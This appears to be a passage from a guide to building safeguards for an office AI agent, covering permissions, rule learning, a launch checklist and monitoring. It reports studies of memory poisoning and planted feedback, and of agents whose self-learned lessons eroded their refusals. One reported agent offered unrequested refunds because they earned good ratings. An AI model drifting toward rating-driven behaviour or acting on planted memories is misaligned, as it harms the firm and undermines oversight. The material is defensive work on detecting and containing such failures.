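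The firm can also declare its own sensitive contexts, as in Hodges's second remedy. A rule that nothing in the personnel folder may leave the firm would have stopped the sick notes from leaking on the first attempt, but it would also have blocked the salary figures. Hodges warns of a similar difficulty with user-declared rules, which can break a site that still serves some pages without encryption. The usual advice to website owners is to start with an HSTS rule that expires after five minutes, then move to a week and then a month, fixing whatever breaks at each stage. A firm could introduce its broader prohibitions the same way, provided that somebody watches closely during the gaps between one rule and the next.

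Google has since moved Chrome towards a stricter default for unlisted sites. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users before first opening any public site without encryption. This default protects people on sites that nobody has listed.

The stricter default is practical because unencrypted page loads have become rare. By about 2020, roughly 95% to 99% of page loads were encrypted. Chrome also doesn't repeat the warning for sites a user visits regularly, and the new default doesn't cover private addresses such as company intranets, where attacks are harder. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

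The office agent, with 60 new contexts a week, is far from that. Its owner can get closer by approving as many harmless contexts as possible in advance, so that the safeguard asks only about the rest. The two browser mechanisms also differ in how strict they are. Hodges recommends that a browser not let users click past an error on a site with an HSTS rule, whereas Chrome's warning about an unlisted site lets them continue. A safeguard could similarly refuse outright when an action breaks a rule the firm has stated, and ask when no stated rule applies.

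### Categories of sensitive sites

An agent that browses the web can reach far more sites than anyone could list. Its maker can instead build in categories, such as banking or health, and have the agent stop or ask on every site in them. This protects even the first visit to a bank's site, as long as the software recognises that the site belongs to a bank.

A category works well only if people want similar treatment for everything in it. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that finance nearly meets this condition. Participants gave standing permission to share data in 24.8% of cases involving a banking tool and 22.6% of those involving a tax tool. The rate varied much more within entertainment, from 34.4% for a web browser to 68.3% for a music service. A single rule would therefore suit most people for finance but often be wrong for entertainment.

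Categories have two weaknesses at a first encounter. A web address that an attacker has just registered may not have a category yet, so the safeguard should treat a missing category as a reason for caution. A category also describes only the site and not the data being sent, so the office agent could send the sick notes through an ordinary email or file-sharing site that a maker would have no good reason to classify as dangerous. The owner should check which categories the product currently covers, how it handles sites in each one, and whether the check applies to reading as well as sending.

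### Other people's decisions

When a new user has no history, a safeguard can draw on other users' decisions. The permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built uses both the user's own decisions and other people's. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no history from the user and 85.1% with a full history.

Most of that improvement came from the user's own decisions. With a full history, a version that ignored other people was right 84.4% of the time. Adding other people's decisions raised that by less than a percentage point, though it reduced the rate of wrong grants from 17.9% to 15.2%. Those decisions would be most useful on the first day, but the software can't tell who is similar to a user who hasn't decided anything yet.

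A few questions at set-up therefore help, but a few more help further. The rate of wrong grants fell steadily as the history grew:

| Queries in the user's history | Requests wrongly granted, out of those the user would refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% |

The ranges overlap because each row represents a fixed share of each user's history, and some users had answered more queries than others.

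Wu and colleagues also report that high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, the predictor would decide 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave 74 to the user. At the same rate, the office agent would still ask the user about roughly 44 of its 60 new contexts each week. The predictor also had the user's history in this test, so the 94.4% figure does not apply to the first day, when there is no history to use.

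Even the lower figures are probably optimistic, because the test included only requests to which participants had answered "always share" or "never share". For data that a task needed, they gave one of those answers only about 45% of the time. The rest of the time, they decided for that occasion only and asked the assistant to check again next time. The test therefore left out the cases where people's decisions depended most on the circumstances.

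Predictions were also least accurate where mistakes matter most. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but 59.1% for payment details and 63.6% for employment details. For payment details, the predictor was mostly too cautious, refusing 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. For employment details, the category closest to the office firm's personnel folder, it granted 28.6% of the requests that users would have refused.

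A firm has another reason to be careful, because an employee's willingness to share their own job details doesn't show whether the firm may share a colleague's.

### Preferences stated at set-up

Users can also describe their preferences in their own words. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people to write a short privacy statement as if configuring an assistant for their phone, which took a median of about eight minutes. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether phone apps could use their camera, contacts, location and so on. The researchers compared these with the decisions language models made with and without the person's statement.

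On average, the statements raised agreement with the individual user only slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4% for GPT-4o and from 67.4% to 69.9% for a model from Mistral. The effect varied widely between people. Agreement rose by 55 points for one user and fell by 33 for another. The statements helped most when people had strong views and acted on them. They tended to reduce agreement when people described themselves as strict but allowed most requests, or the reverse.

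Closer agreement with the user is not always safer. In six of the test scenarios, the request brought the user no benefit or was unrelated to the app's purpose, so the researchers expected a refusal. Users approved 45% of these requests, and an assistant that copied them perfectly would have done the same. GPT-4o, given the users' statements, approved about 13%. Six scenarios are a small sample, and the apps were all well known, which may have made people more trusting. But the result fits the other evidence that people grant more access than they need to.

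A statement can also make a cautious model more permissive. Overall, the statements reduced how often models allowed something the user had refused, but on the six sensitive scenarios they raised the Mistral model's rate of such errors from 4.4% to 8.8%.

When users disagreed with GPT-4o about allowing a request, they switched to the model's decision 49% of the time after reading its explanation. Those who had first allowed the request switched 60% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had refused it. This suggests that users tolerate a somewhat stricter safeguard, although Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish a correct explanation from a merely persuasive one.

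If the software accepted GPT-4o's approvals only at 100% confidence and its refusals at 50% or more, it could decide 64% of requests without allowing anything the user had refused. The other published error rates imply that about 65% of all GPT-4o's decisions were refusals, and that about 30% of those refusals were wrong. Both figures almost exactly match the results at this setting. The software must therefore have avoided wrong approvals by approving almost nothing. In effect, it refused whatever the model refused and asked the user about the rest.

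It may still be reasonable for a new safeguard to start by using the model's judgement to refuse actions, before the owner trusts it to approve them. The same principle suggests that a written statement should be able to tighten the base safeguard but not loosen it. If the office manager wrote "the bookkeeper can have whatever the bookkeeper needs", the safeguard would ignore it, while "medical information never leaves the firm" would take effect at once. Permissions would need a separate, narrow rule for each type of data and recipient.

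The researchers also gave the model eight of the user's actual decisions. Wrong approvals fell by five to seven points, but wrong refusals rose by seven or eight, so overall agreement did not improve. Longer statements were only slightly better than short ones, and it made little difference whether the questions were about phones or privacy in general. This is mildly encouraging for agents, but the models already had a great deal of information about popular phone apps, and they have none about one firm's folders until somebody provides it.

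### A trial period

A trial can reveal contexts nobody would think to mention in a questionnaire. AgentGuardian, Abaev and colleagues' profiling system, groups similar tool inputs and writes a pattern that covers each group. It also learns the usual order of tool calls, hours of work, and input length.

The researchers tested it on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, the system learned from 60 harmless runs and then judged 40 new harmless runs and 10 runs with misleading or malicious inputs. It caught 18 of the 20 bad runs. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 1% to 32%.

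It also wrongly rejected eight of the 80 harmless runs, or 10%. It flagged another six because the agent's own model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues reasonably do not count these real errors as false alarms, but the user would still have seen 14 of 80 harmless requests interrupted.

Many of the bad inputs were easy to recognise, such as malformed email addresses, a folder of system programs, and computer complaints with a suspicious command added at the end. The salary email would be harder to recognise, because the bookkeeper is a familiar recipient and attaching a file is a normal step. A profile would catch the email only if it distinguished the personnel folder from the others.

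A learned pattern may accept inputs that it appears to exclude. In the paper's example, a rule for reading files supposedly limits the agent to text files in two folders. However, the last alternative in the printed pattern matches any path without spaces, so the rule would also accept a text file in a personnel folder. The owner should therefore test learned rules on cases they should reject, instead of relying on descriptions of the rules.

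The profile may also fit badly after the agent's model changes. With a smaller model, the number of harmless runs that went wrong rose from six to 37. A change of model is therefore a good reason to repeat at least part of the trial.

The most important assumption is that nothing bad happens during the trial, because the system records whatever happens as normal. This is unlikely to hold for the office agent. In its first 1,000 calls, 250 contexts appear exactly once. If 2% of contexts are sensitive, about five of those 250 are. People report only one harmful use in five, so about four of the five would enter the profile as approved behaviour. If the agent keeps using them, they will eventually cost the firm about 10,000 dollars.

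Abaev and colleagues suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Excluding every input that occurred only once would remove all five sensitive contexts, but also about 245 harmless ones, which the safeguard would later block. A review would keep the harmless ones. Reviewing all 250 at a dollar each would cost $250, and a reviewer who caught only 60% of the four unreported sensitive contexts would still save the firm about $6,000.

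The agent should also be kept from doing harm during the trial. It can work on copies of files and save emails as drafts, so that the reviewer sees what it would have sent. The drafts have to include their attachments, because without them the reviewer could not see the problem with the salary email.

No trial of reasonable length will cover everything. After a one-week trial, about 25% of the office agent's calls would still be in new contexts, and a strict profile would block about 250 calls in the second week. After a ten-week trial, it would block about 60 a week. The owner can shorten the trial by including rare work, such as the quarterly payroll, a refund, or an employee's departure, instead of waiting for it to occur.

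### Warm-up tasks

Ordinary tasks can give the safeguard something to learn from and also make the agent's model more cautious. Sun and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, including a bank, a hospital and an email account. The requests involved harms such as fraud and unauthorised access. Each request came either first in the session or after 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 harmless tasks. Another model judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

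| Model | Safe as first task | After 1 task | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
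| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 91.8% |

Much of the improvement came within the first five or ten tasks, the number Sun and colleagues recommend. But the choice of model mattered more. Gemma 4 26B was safer on its first task than any other model was after 20.

The harmless tasks contained no information about safety. The researchers suspect that a series of ordinary requests puts the model more firmly into the role of an agent, and that this role makes it more cautious. In support, they found that when a harmful request came later in the session, the model's internal state on receiving it was closer to the states that usually preceded safe behaviour.

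The researchers also altered the session history to see which part of it mattered. The models became safer even when short, agreeable replies such as "Sure, I can help" replaced their real work on the warm-up tasks, so the effect came mainly from the requests. But the fake replies also led some models to stop using their tools. Llama 3.1 8B's score on one tool-use test fell from 78% to 50%. When the models had done the warm-up tasks properly, their scores changed little. An instruction to be safe improved behaviour throughout the session, but the models were still less safe at the start than later on.

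The effect also appeared on two existing safety tests. After 20 real tasks, the average gain was 23 points on a test with openly harmful requests and eight points on one with subtler dangers. The office agent's main risk is probably closer to the second kind, because the office manager's request is honest and the harm comes from what the agent attaches.

A warm-up changes how cautious the model is, but it doesn't teach the safeguard what this firm regards as private. Its benefit also depends on the conversation history, so each new session needs its own warm-up, whereas what a safeguard has learned and stored can last for months.

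Sun and colleagues did not test the leading closed models or combine the warm-up with a learning safeguard. Their sessions stopped at 20 tasks, so the results do not cover much longer sessions or those in which software shortens the history to save space. An owner can check the effect with little effort by giving the agent the same harmful test requests at the start of a session and after ten ordinary tasks. If the results are the same, the warm-up is unnecessary.

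### A checklist before launch

The order matters because each step reduces the number of contexts that the next has to deal with.

1. Write down what the agent must never do, such as send medical or disciplinary records outside the firm, and enforce it with fixed rules that the model cannot override.
2. Enter known recipients, accounts and bank details from the firm's own records. Do not let the agent learn them from incoming messages.
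3. Turn on the maker's lists and site categories, and test several entries from each on every device.
4. Choose a default for everything else according to how much harm an action could do and whether anybody could undo it.
5. Ask the people responsible for each type of data about specific cases. Let general statements tighten the rules, and grant permissions only for a named type of data and recipient.
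6. Run a trial on copies and drafts, including rare work such as payroll. Have someone who knows the firm review every context before it enters the profile, especially those that occurred once.
7. Test the finished safeguard on harmful and harmless actions in contexts that were not in the trial. Then restart it and check that it still has its rules.
8. Compare the model's behaviour at the start of a session and after ten ordinary tasks, and add a warm-up with invented data if it makes a difference.
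9. Start with a few folders and tools, and add others one at a time. Each addition brings new contexts, so repeat the relevant steps before the agent gets access.

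## Updating the safeguard from use

The safeguard will make mistakes however well the owner prepares it, and each correction has to change how it handles more than the original case. The office manager's complaint about the personnel email shows that one email was a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may send a sick note to an insurer, or a contract to the employee it concerns. If the safeguard learns too narrow a lesson, the same leak can happen again in a slightly different form. If the lesson is too broad, a prohibition stops useful work and a permission lets new kinds of harm through.

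### From a report to a rule

LiSA, the learning safeguard that Kim and colleagues at Google published in May 2026, handles this in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, a small language model allows or refuses each action, and people report its mistakes.
2. At the end of the day, a larger model turns the reports into at most three general rules, each recommending one verdict. One such rule allowed people in confidential roles to share public information, such as the dates of a conference.
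3. Software groups all the reported cases by similarity. If a group contains both verdicts, the software writes narrower rules about what separates them. In one group, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not a meeting of a fringe group.
4. The software merges general rules that say nearly the same thing, and keeps a count of the confirmations and contradictions for each.
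5. When the agent next attempts something similar, the software retrieves up to two general and two narrow rules. It discards any general rule with too little evidence behind it. Narrow rules skip this test, because their purpose is to warn the model that similar cases have had opposite answers.
6. The small model checks whether each remaining rule fits the action, then decides. If no rules remain, it decides as it would have without any memory, so it acts as the base safeguard.

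Suppose the office agent's safeguard has received one report about the sick notes and another that it stopped an employee from getting a copy of their own contract. Both involve personnel files, but the safeguard should block the first disclosure and allow the second. A narrow rule could let personnel files go only to the personnel department and the person they concern.

LiSA's rules are advice to a model, which can misapply or ignore them, so they can't replace fixed rules.

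### How much evidence a rule needs

LiSA estimates each general rule's reliability, meaning the chance that it gives the right verdict on the next case it applies to. This lets it distinguish a rule confirmed once from one confirmed 58 times, even if neither has been contradicted. At first, LiSA treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s confirmations and c contradictions, the reliability follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which narrows as evidence accumulates. LiSA uses the 5% point of this distribution as its estimate, so there is a 95% chance that the true reliability is higher.

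With no contradictions, the chance that the reliability is below x is x^(s + 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

| Confirmations, with no contradictions | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 58 | 0.95 |
| 750 | 0.996 |

By default, a general rule applies once its lower bound reaches 0.55. This takes five confirmations if there are no contradictions, about seven if there is one, and about 15 if there are five.

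The owner can set a stricter threshold for allowing than for refusing, and in the office example the two should be far apart. Allowing is better than refusing only if fewer than 0.4% of the actions are harmful, so a permission would need a lower bound of 0.996, or about 750 clean confirmations. Above that rate refusing is better, and a single report is more than enough to justify it. Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds, but their short tests did not show that these work, because most surviving rules soon had so much support that the exact threshold hardly mattered.

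At the office firm's reporting rate, waiting for five reports before blocking anything would cost $12,500 per sensitive context. The safeguard should therefore block the exact context after one credible report, and require more evidence only to extend the block to other contexts.

Checking 750 uses of one permission is impractical. For a single narrow context, Robinson's formula requires only five checked harmless uses, because it starts from the 2% of new contexts that are sensitive instead of treating all reliabilities as equally likely. This is reasonable when every use involves the same data and recipient, because one answer probably fits them all. A general permission covers many different contexts, so counting harmless uses is a poor way to justify it. The person responsible for the data can state the permission directly instead.

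LiSA's counts can also overstate the evidence. A new rule gets credit for every report from that day with the same verdict, whatever the report was about. If people report seven leaks and one wrong block, a new rule against sending sick notes starts with seven confirmations and one contradiction. That is enough to pass the threshold, even if only one of the leaks involved a sick note. If the software merges two similar rules from the same day, it adds their counts, so each report counts twice. A stricter design would count a report toward a rule only once, and only if the rule applies to that case.

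### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day drawn from two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful requests to agents. After each day's update, they scored the safeguard on cases it had not learned from.

The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. For refusals, precision is the share of refused actions that deserved refusal, and recall is the share of actions deserving refusal that the safeguard refused. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. Kim and colleagues calculated F1 separately for refusals and permissions, then averaged the two.

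The researchers compared LiSA with the base safeguard and three other designs. Synapse retrieves similar past cases, ReasoningBank writes general rules but has no threshold for using them, and AGrail keeps checklists. They adapted all three to learn from the same reports.

| Design | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
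| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Base safeguard, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

General rules can help a lot when the reports behind them are correct, but one wrong report can become a rule that affects many later decisions. This is why ReasoningBank did much better than Synapse when all the reports were correct and slightly worse when 20% were wrong. LiSA's threshold mainly protects against this problem. Removing it lowered the score to 0.854 when 20% of the reports were wrong, but only to 0.959 when none were. With no wrong reports, removing the narrow rules lowered the score more, to 0.931.

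The choice of model for writing the rules also matters. When Kim and colleagues had the small model that makes the daily decisions write the rules too, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.915. The rule-writing model runs only when there are reports to process, so a larger one is worth the extra money.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard designed to learn without user reports. The safeguard stores a list of safety checks for each type of action. For example, before the agent moves a file, a check might look for an existing file that the move would overwrite. When the agent attempts an action similar to an earlier one, one copy of a language model revises the list. A second copy carries out the checks, using other software if necessary, and deletes any that seem redundant or wrong. In one test, the lists settled after about four repetitions.

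Learning helped AGrail more when the underlying model was weaker. On types of task it had not learned from, accuracy rose from 65.9% without memory to 77.8% with continued learning for GPT-4o-mini, and from 89.7% to 94.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker model, the results also depended heavily on the order of the cases. Like a general classifier, AGrail must be given a firm's private rules.

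### What the tests leave out

In Kim and colleagues' simulation, LiSA receives a correction for every mistake at the end of the day. At the office firm, people complain about wrong blocks but don't report most leaks, so LiSA would learn more slowly and from a biased sample of its mistakes.

Like any measure of final accuracy, the scores leave out the harm done while LiSA is learning. F1 also gives no extra weight to misses, although a miss costs the office firm 250 times as much as a false alarm.

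The wrong reports in the simulation were random and independent, but real ones can all err in the same direction, for instance when a manager misunderstands a policy and reports every correct block as a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the cases came from benchmarks, not live use. They kept variations of the same scenario from appearing in both the learning and the test data, which avoids the worst flaw of ordinary random splits, but a new case from the same benchmark is still easier than a true first encounter.

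If people report only mistakes, a rule that prevents mistakes also receives little new evidence that it works. This is similar to the selective labels problem in fraud detection. To find out whether an old rule still works, its owner has to review some of its decisions.

### How far one answer should spread

A single approval predicts a user's other choices better in some areas than in others. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything within each of two areas, entertainment and the smart home. The figure was about half for work, health and social matters, and 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. A safeguard could reasonably apply a user's answer about a music service to a film service, but it would have little basis for applying an answer about a bank statement to a tax return.

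One reason to let the safeguard extend refusals more broadly than approvals is that a wrongly extended approval can do more harm. If the safeguard extends the ban on sick notes to all outside recipients, and the insurer should have received them, the firm loses about 10 dollars of work before somebody lifts the block. Extending an approval for invoices to all files could expose the personnel folder.

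Broad refusals can block a lot of permitted access even when they come straight from a written policy. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied rules that one of the authors and three language models wrote from five published access policies. When the policy text contained an explicit restriction, such as "only X may do this", 50% to 70% of the resulting prohibitions were wrong, depending on the writer, usually because another part of the policy granted access that the restriction seemed to rule out. Without a check, the prohibitions would have blocked 16% to 78% of everything the policies allowed. Some other prohibitions matched no request, so they gave no protection.

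Replaying a new rule against past actions and existing permissions before it takes effect catches refusals and approvals that are too broad. Overly broad refusals will also lead to complaints later, but overly broad approvals won't, so the best warning of those is a sudden rise in the number of new contexts the rule matches.

### When silence counts as approval

A safeguard could collect evidence quickly by treating every unreported action as a success. In the office example, though, about a third of sensitive contexts produce no report in their first five uses. With LiSA's default threshold, those five uses would be enough for the safeguard to permit actions in those contexts.

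An agent's own memories can pose a related danger. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models became less safe. On one set of browser tasks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Adding the same amount of other text to the instructions had almost no effect, so the lessons themselves were responsible. The lessons described how to get things done and contained nothing about when to stop. In a version that kept learning, safety did not recover. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm but made the agents refuse some harmless requests.

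Apparent success can mislead an agent even when people do give feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a customer service agent that learned to offer refunds nobody had asked for, because refunds had earned good ratings. It also reports that a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after the agent had summarised strategies from its earlier work.

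The figures for these agents don't apply directly to a safeguard, which learns what to permit rather than how to act. But a safeguard that learns from completed tasks has the same gap in its evidence, since a leak nobody noticed looks like a success. The drift is hard to spot in ordinary use, but an owner can detect it by giving the safeguard the same harmful test actions every week, without carrying them out or letting it learn from them.

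### Planted reports and memories

Someone who wants to change the safeguard can try to supply the evidence it learns from. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's votes on answers could lastingly change a model for everyone if the developer trained it on such feedback. Unplanned feedback can also be harmful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

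Counting reports, as LiSA does, offers little protection against a determined attacker. Five false reports count the same as five honest ones, and raising the threshold to ten only means the attacker has to send ten. The safeguard needs to record who sent each report and count repeated reports from one person about the same thing as a single report.

Attackers can also plant material in a document or web page that an agent reads and stores, which is called memory poisoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems and found that one planted item affected later tasks in all of them. *MemPoison* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested were vulnerable, and that material from tools or other agents did more damage than material from users. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents that store and retrieve more readily perform better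 on long tasks but are more exposed to poisoning, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover the problem.

An empty memory seems to be the easiest to poison, so memory poisoning is partly a cold-start problem. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that looks up hospital records. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when its memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient. The test used a small model and only one pair of patients. In the larger tests by Yang and colleagues, about 50 sessions of harmless history weakened the attacks but didn't stop them. With that history, the planted item affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, but in the most exposed system it affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.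 Loading checked entries before launch is therefore worthwhile but isn't a complete defence.

Companies already make attempts of this kind. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and their attempts worked better on some assistants than on others. A supplier could have a similar motive for getting onto the office agent's list of approved payees.

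The simplest protection is to decide who may change which rules. Material from outside the firm should never count as evidence for granting a permission, and somebody responsible for the data should have to confirm any report that would loosen a rule. Warning signs include a burst of similar reports from one person and a permission that traces back to an incoming email.

### Old permissions and lost lessons

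A permission can be correct when somebody grants it and wrong a year later. If the firm changes bookkeepers, the old one's address may still be on the approved list. Regular use does not show that the permission is still right, because the agent may be repeating a mistake.

One remedy is to give evidence less weight as it ages. Suppose a permission's confirmations lose half their weight every six months. A permission with 58 confirmations starts with a lower bound of 0.95, which falls to about 0.90 after six months and 0.82 after a year. If the threshold is 0.9, the permission lapses after about six and a half months unless somebody checks it again. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried a similar system, in which trust in stored entries declined with age, and found the threshold hard to set because a strict one could reject every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

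Fading is also too slow when the reason for a permission suddenly ends. A permission for the bookkeeper, however many confirmations it has, should end when the bookkeeper's contract does.

With prohibitions, the opposite problem is that a safeguard can lose a lesson that still matters. LiSA rebuilds its general rules after each day of reports, and a rule keeps the evidence from its later use only if its wording stays the same, so a reworded rule may drop below the threshold. Since the model receives at most two general rules at a time, newer rules can also displace an older one that fits better.

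Limiting the size of the memory can remove one kind of rule entirely. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati ranked candidate rules by two common measures and kept only the top ones. In all 24 combinations of policy, size limit and measure, every surviving rule was a refusal, because permissions were rarer and had much less support. In an office where complaints about wrong blocks outnumber reports of leaks, the surviving rules could all be permissions.

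After each update, the owner can check for forgetting by replaying every past reported leak and seeing whether the safeguard would now allow any of them.

### Promotion, expiry and rollback

For the office agent, the evidence supports the following rules for promotion, the step from a single verdict to a rule that covers other cases:

1. After one credible report of harm, block that exact context at once.
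2. Before extending the block to similar contexts, replay it against past actions and existing permissions. If it would stop work that somebody has knowingly approved, narrow it.
3. Limit each approval to one type of data and one recipient. Extend it only if the person responsible for the data agrees to the wider wording.
4. Count only outcomes that somebody has checked. Ignore silence, the agent's own account and anything an outsider wrote.
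5. Record who or what each rule came from, the reason for it and the date.

Permissions should expire after a fixed period, such as six months, or as soon as a contract ends, a recipient's details change or the person who granted them leaves. Blocks should stay until somebody removes them. In its principles for protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) also recommends checking stored entries for age and tampering each time the system retrieves them, and letting users review and delete them.

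To roll back a bad update, the owner needs a copy of the rules from before each update and a log of which rules influenced each decision. The owner can then restore the earlier permissions but keep any blocks added since, unless the blocks are the problem. The log shows which actions the faulty permission let through, so somebody can deal with the harm.

Deleting one bad entry may not be enough, because Yang and colleagues found in the *MemoryDojo* tests that planted material spread into entries the agent wrote later. Even with the simpler attacks, these later entries were involved in 18% to 40% of the cases in which the material resurfaced. The owner has to trace and remove everything derived from the bad entry. Microsoft's principles call for a record of what changed in memory, when, why and from where, which would make it possible to trace those entries.

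### What to check each week

The owner should track misses and false alarms separately. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati compared learned rules with a trained classifier on one real policy. With four of the five ways of choosing the rules, the rules looked better than the classifier on one type of error and worse on the other, so a single score could have favored either method.

| Weekly figure | Warning sign | Likely cause |
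|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in a random sample of those that learned permissions allowed | any | a permission is too broad or out of date |
| Harmless actions in a random sample of blocks | a rise after an update | a refusal has spread too far |
| Harmful test actions that the safeguard would allow | a rise | silence or success has counted as approval |
| Past leaks that it would now allow | any | it has lost a lesson |
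| New contexts that each permission matched | a sudden jump | an approval has spread too far |
| Permissions added or widened without a named approver | any | planted material or a software fault |
| Share of reports from the most active reporter | a sudden rise | planted reports, or one person's misunderstanding |
| Days from the first harmful use to the block | a rise | people are noticing or reporting less |

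One week's sample can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a small one. If a reviewer checks 50 allowed actions and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%. It would take 15 such harm-free weeks to lower that limit to 0.4%, the point at which allowing becomes better than denying, and the reviewer would have to start counting again whenever the rules changed substantially.
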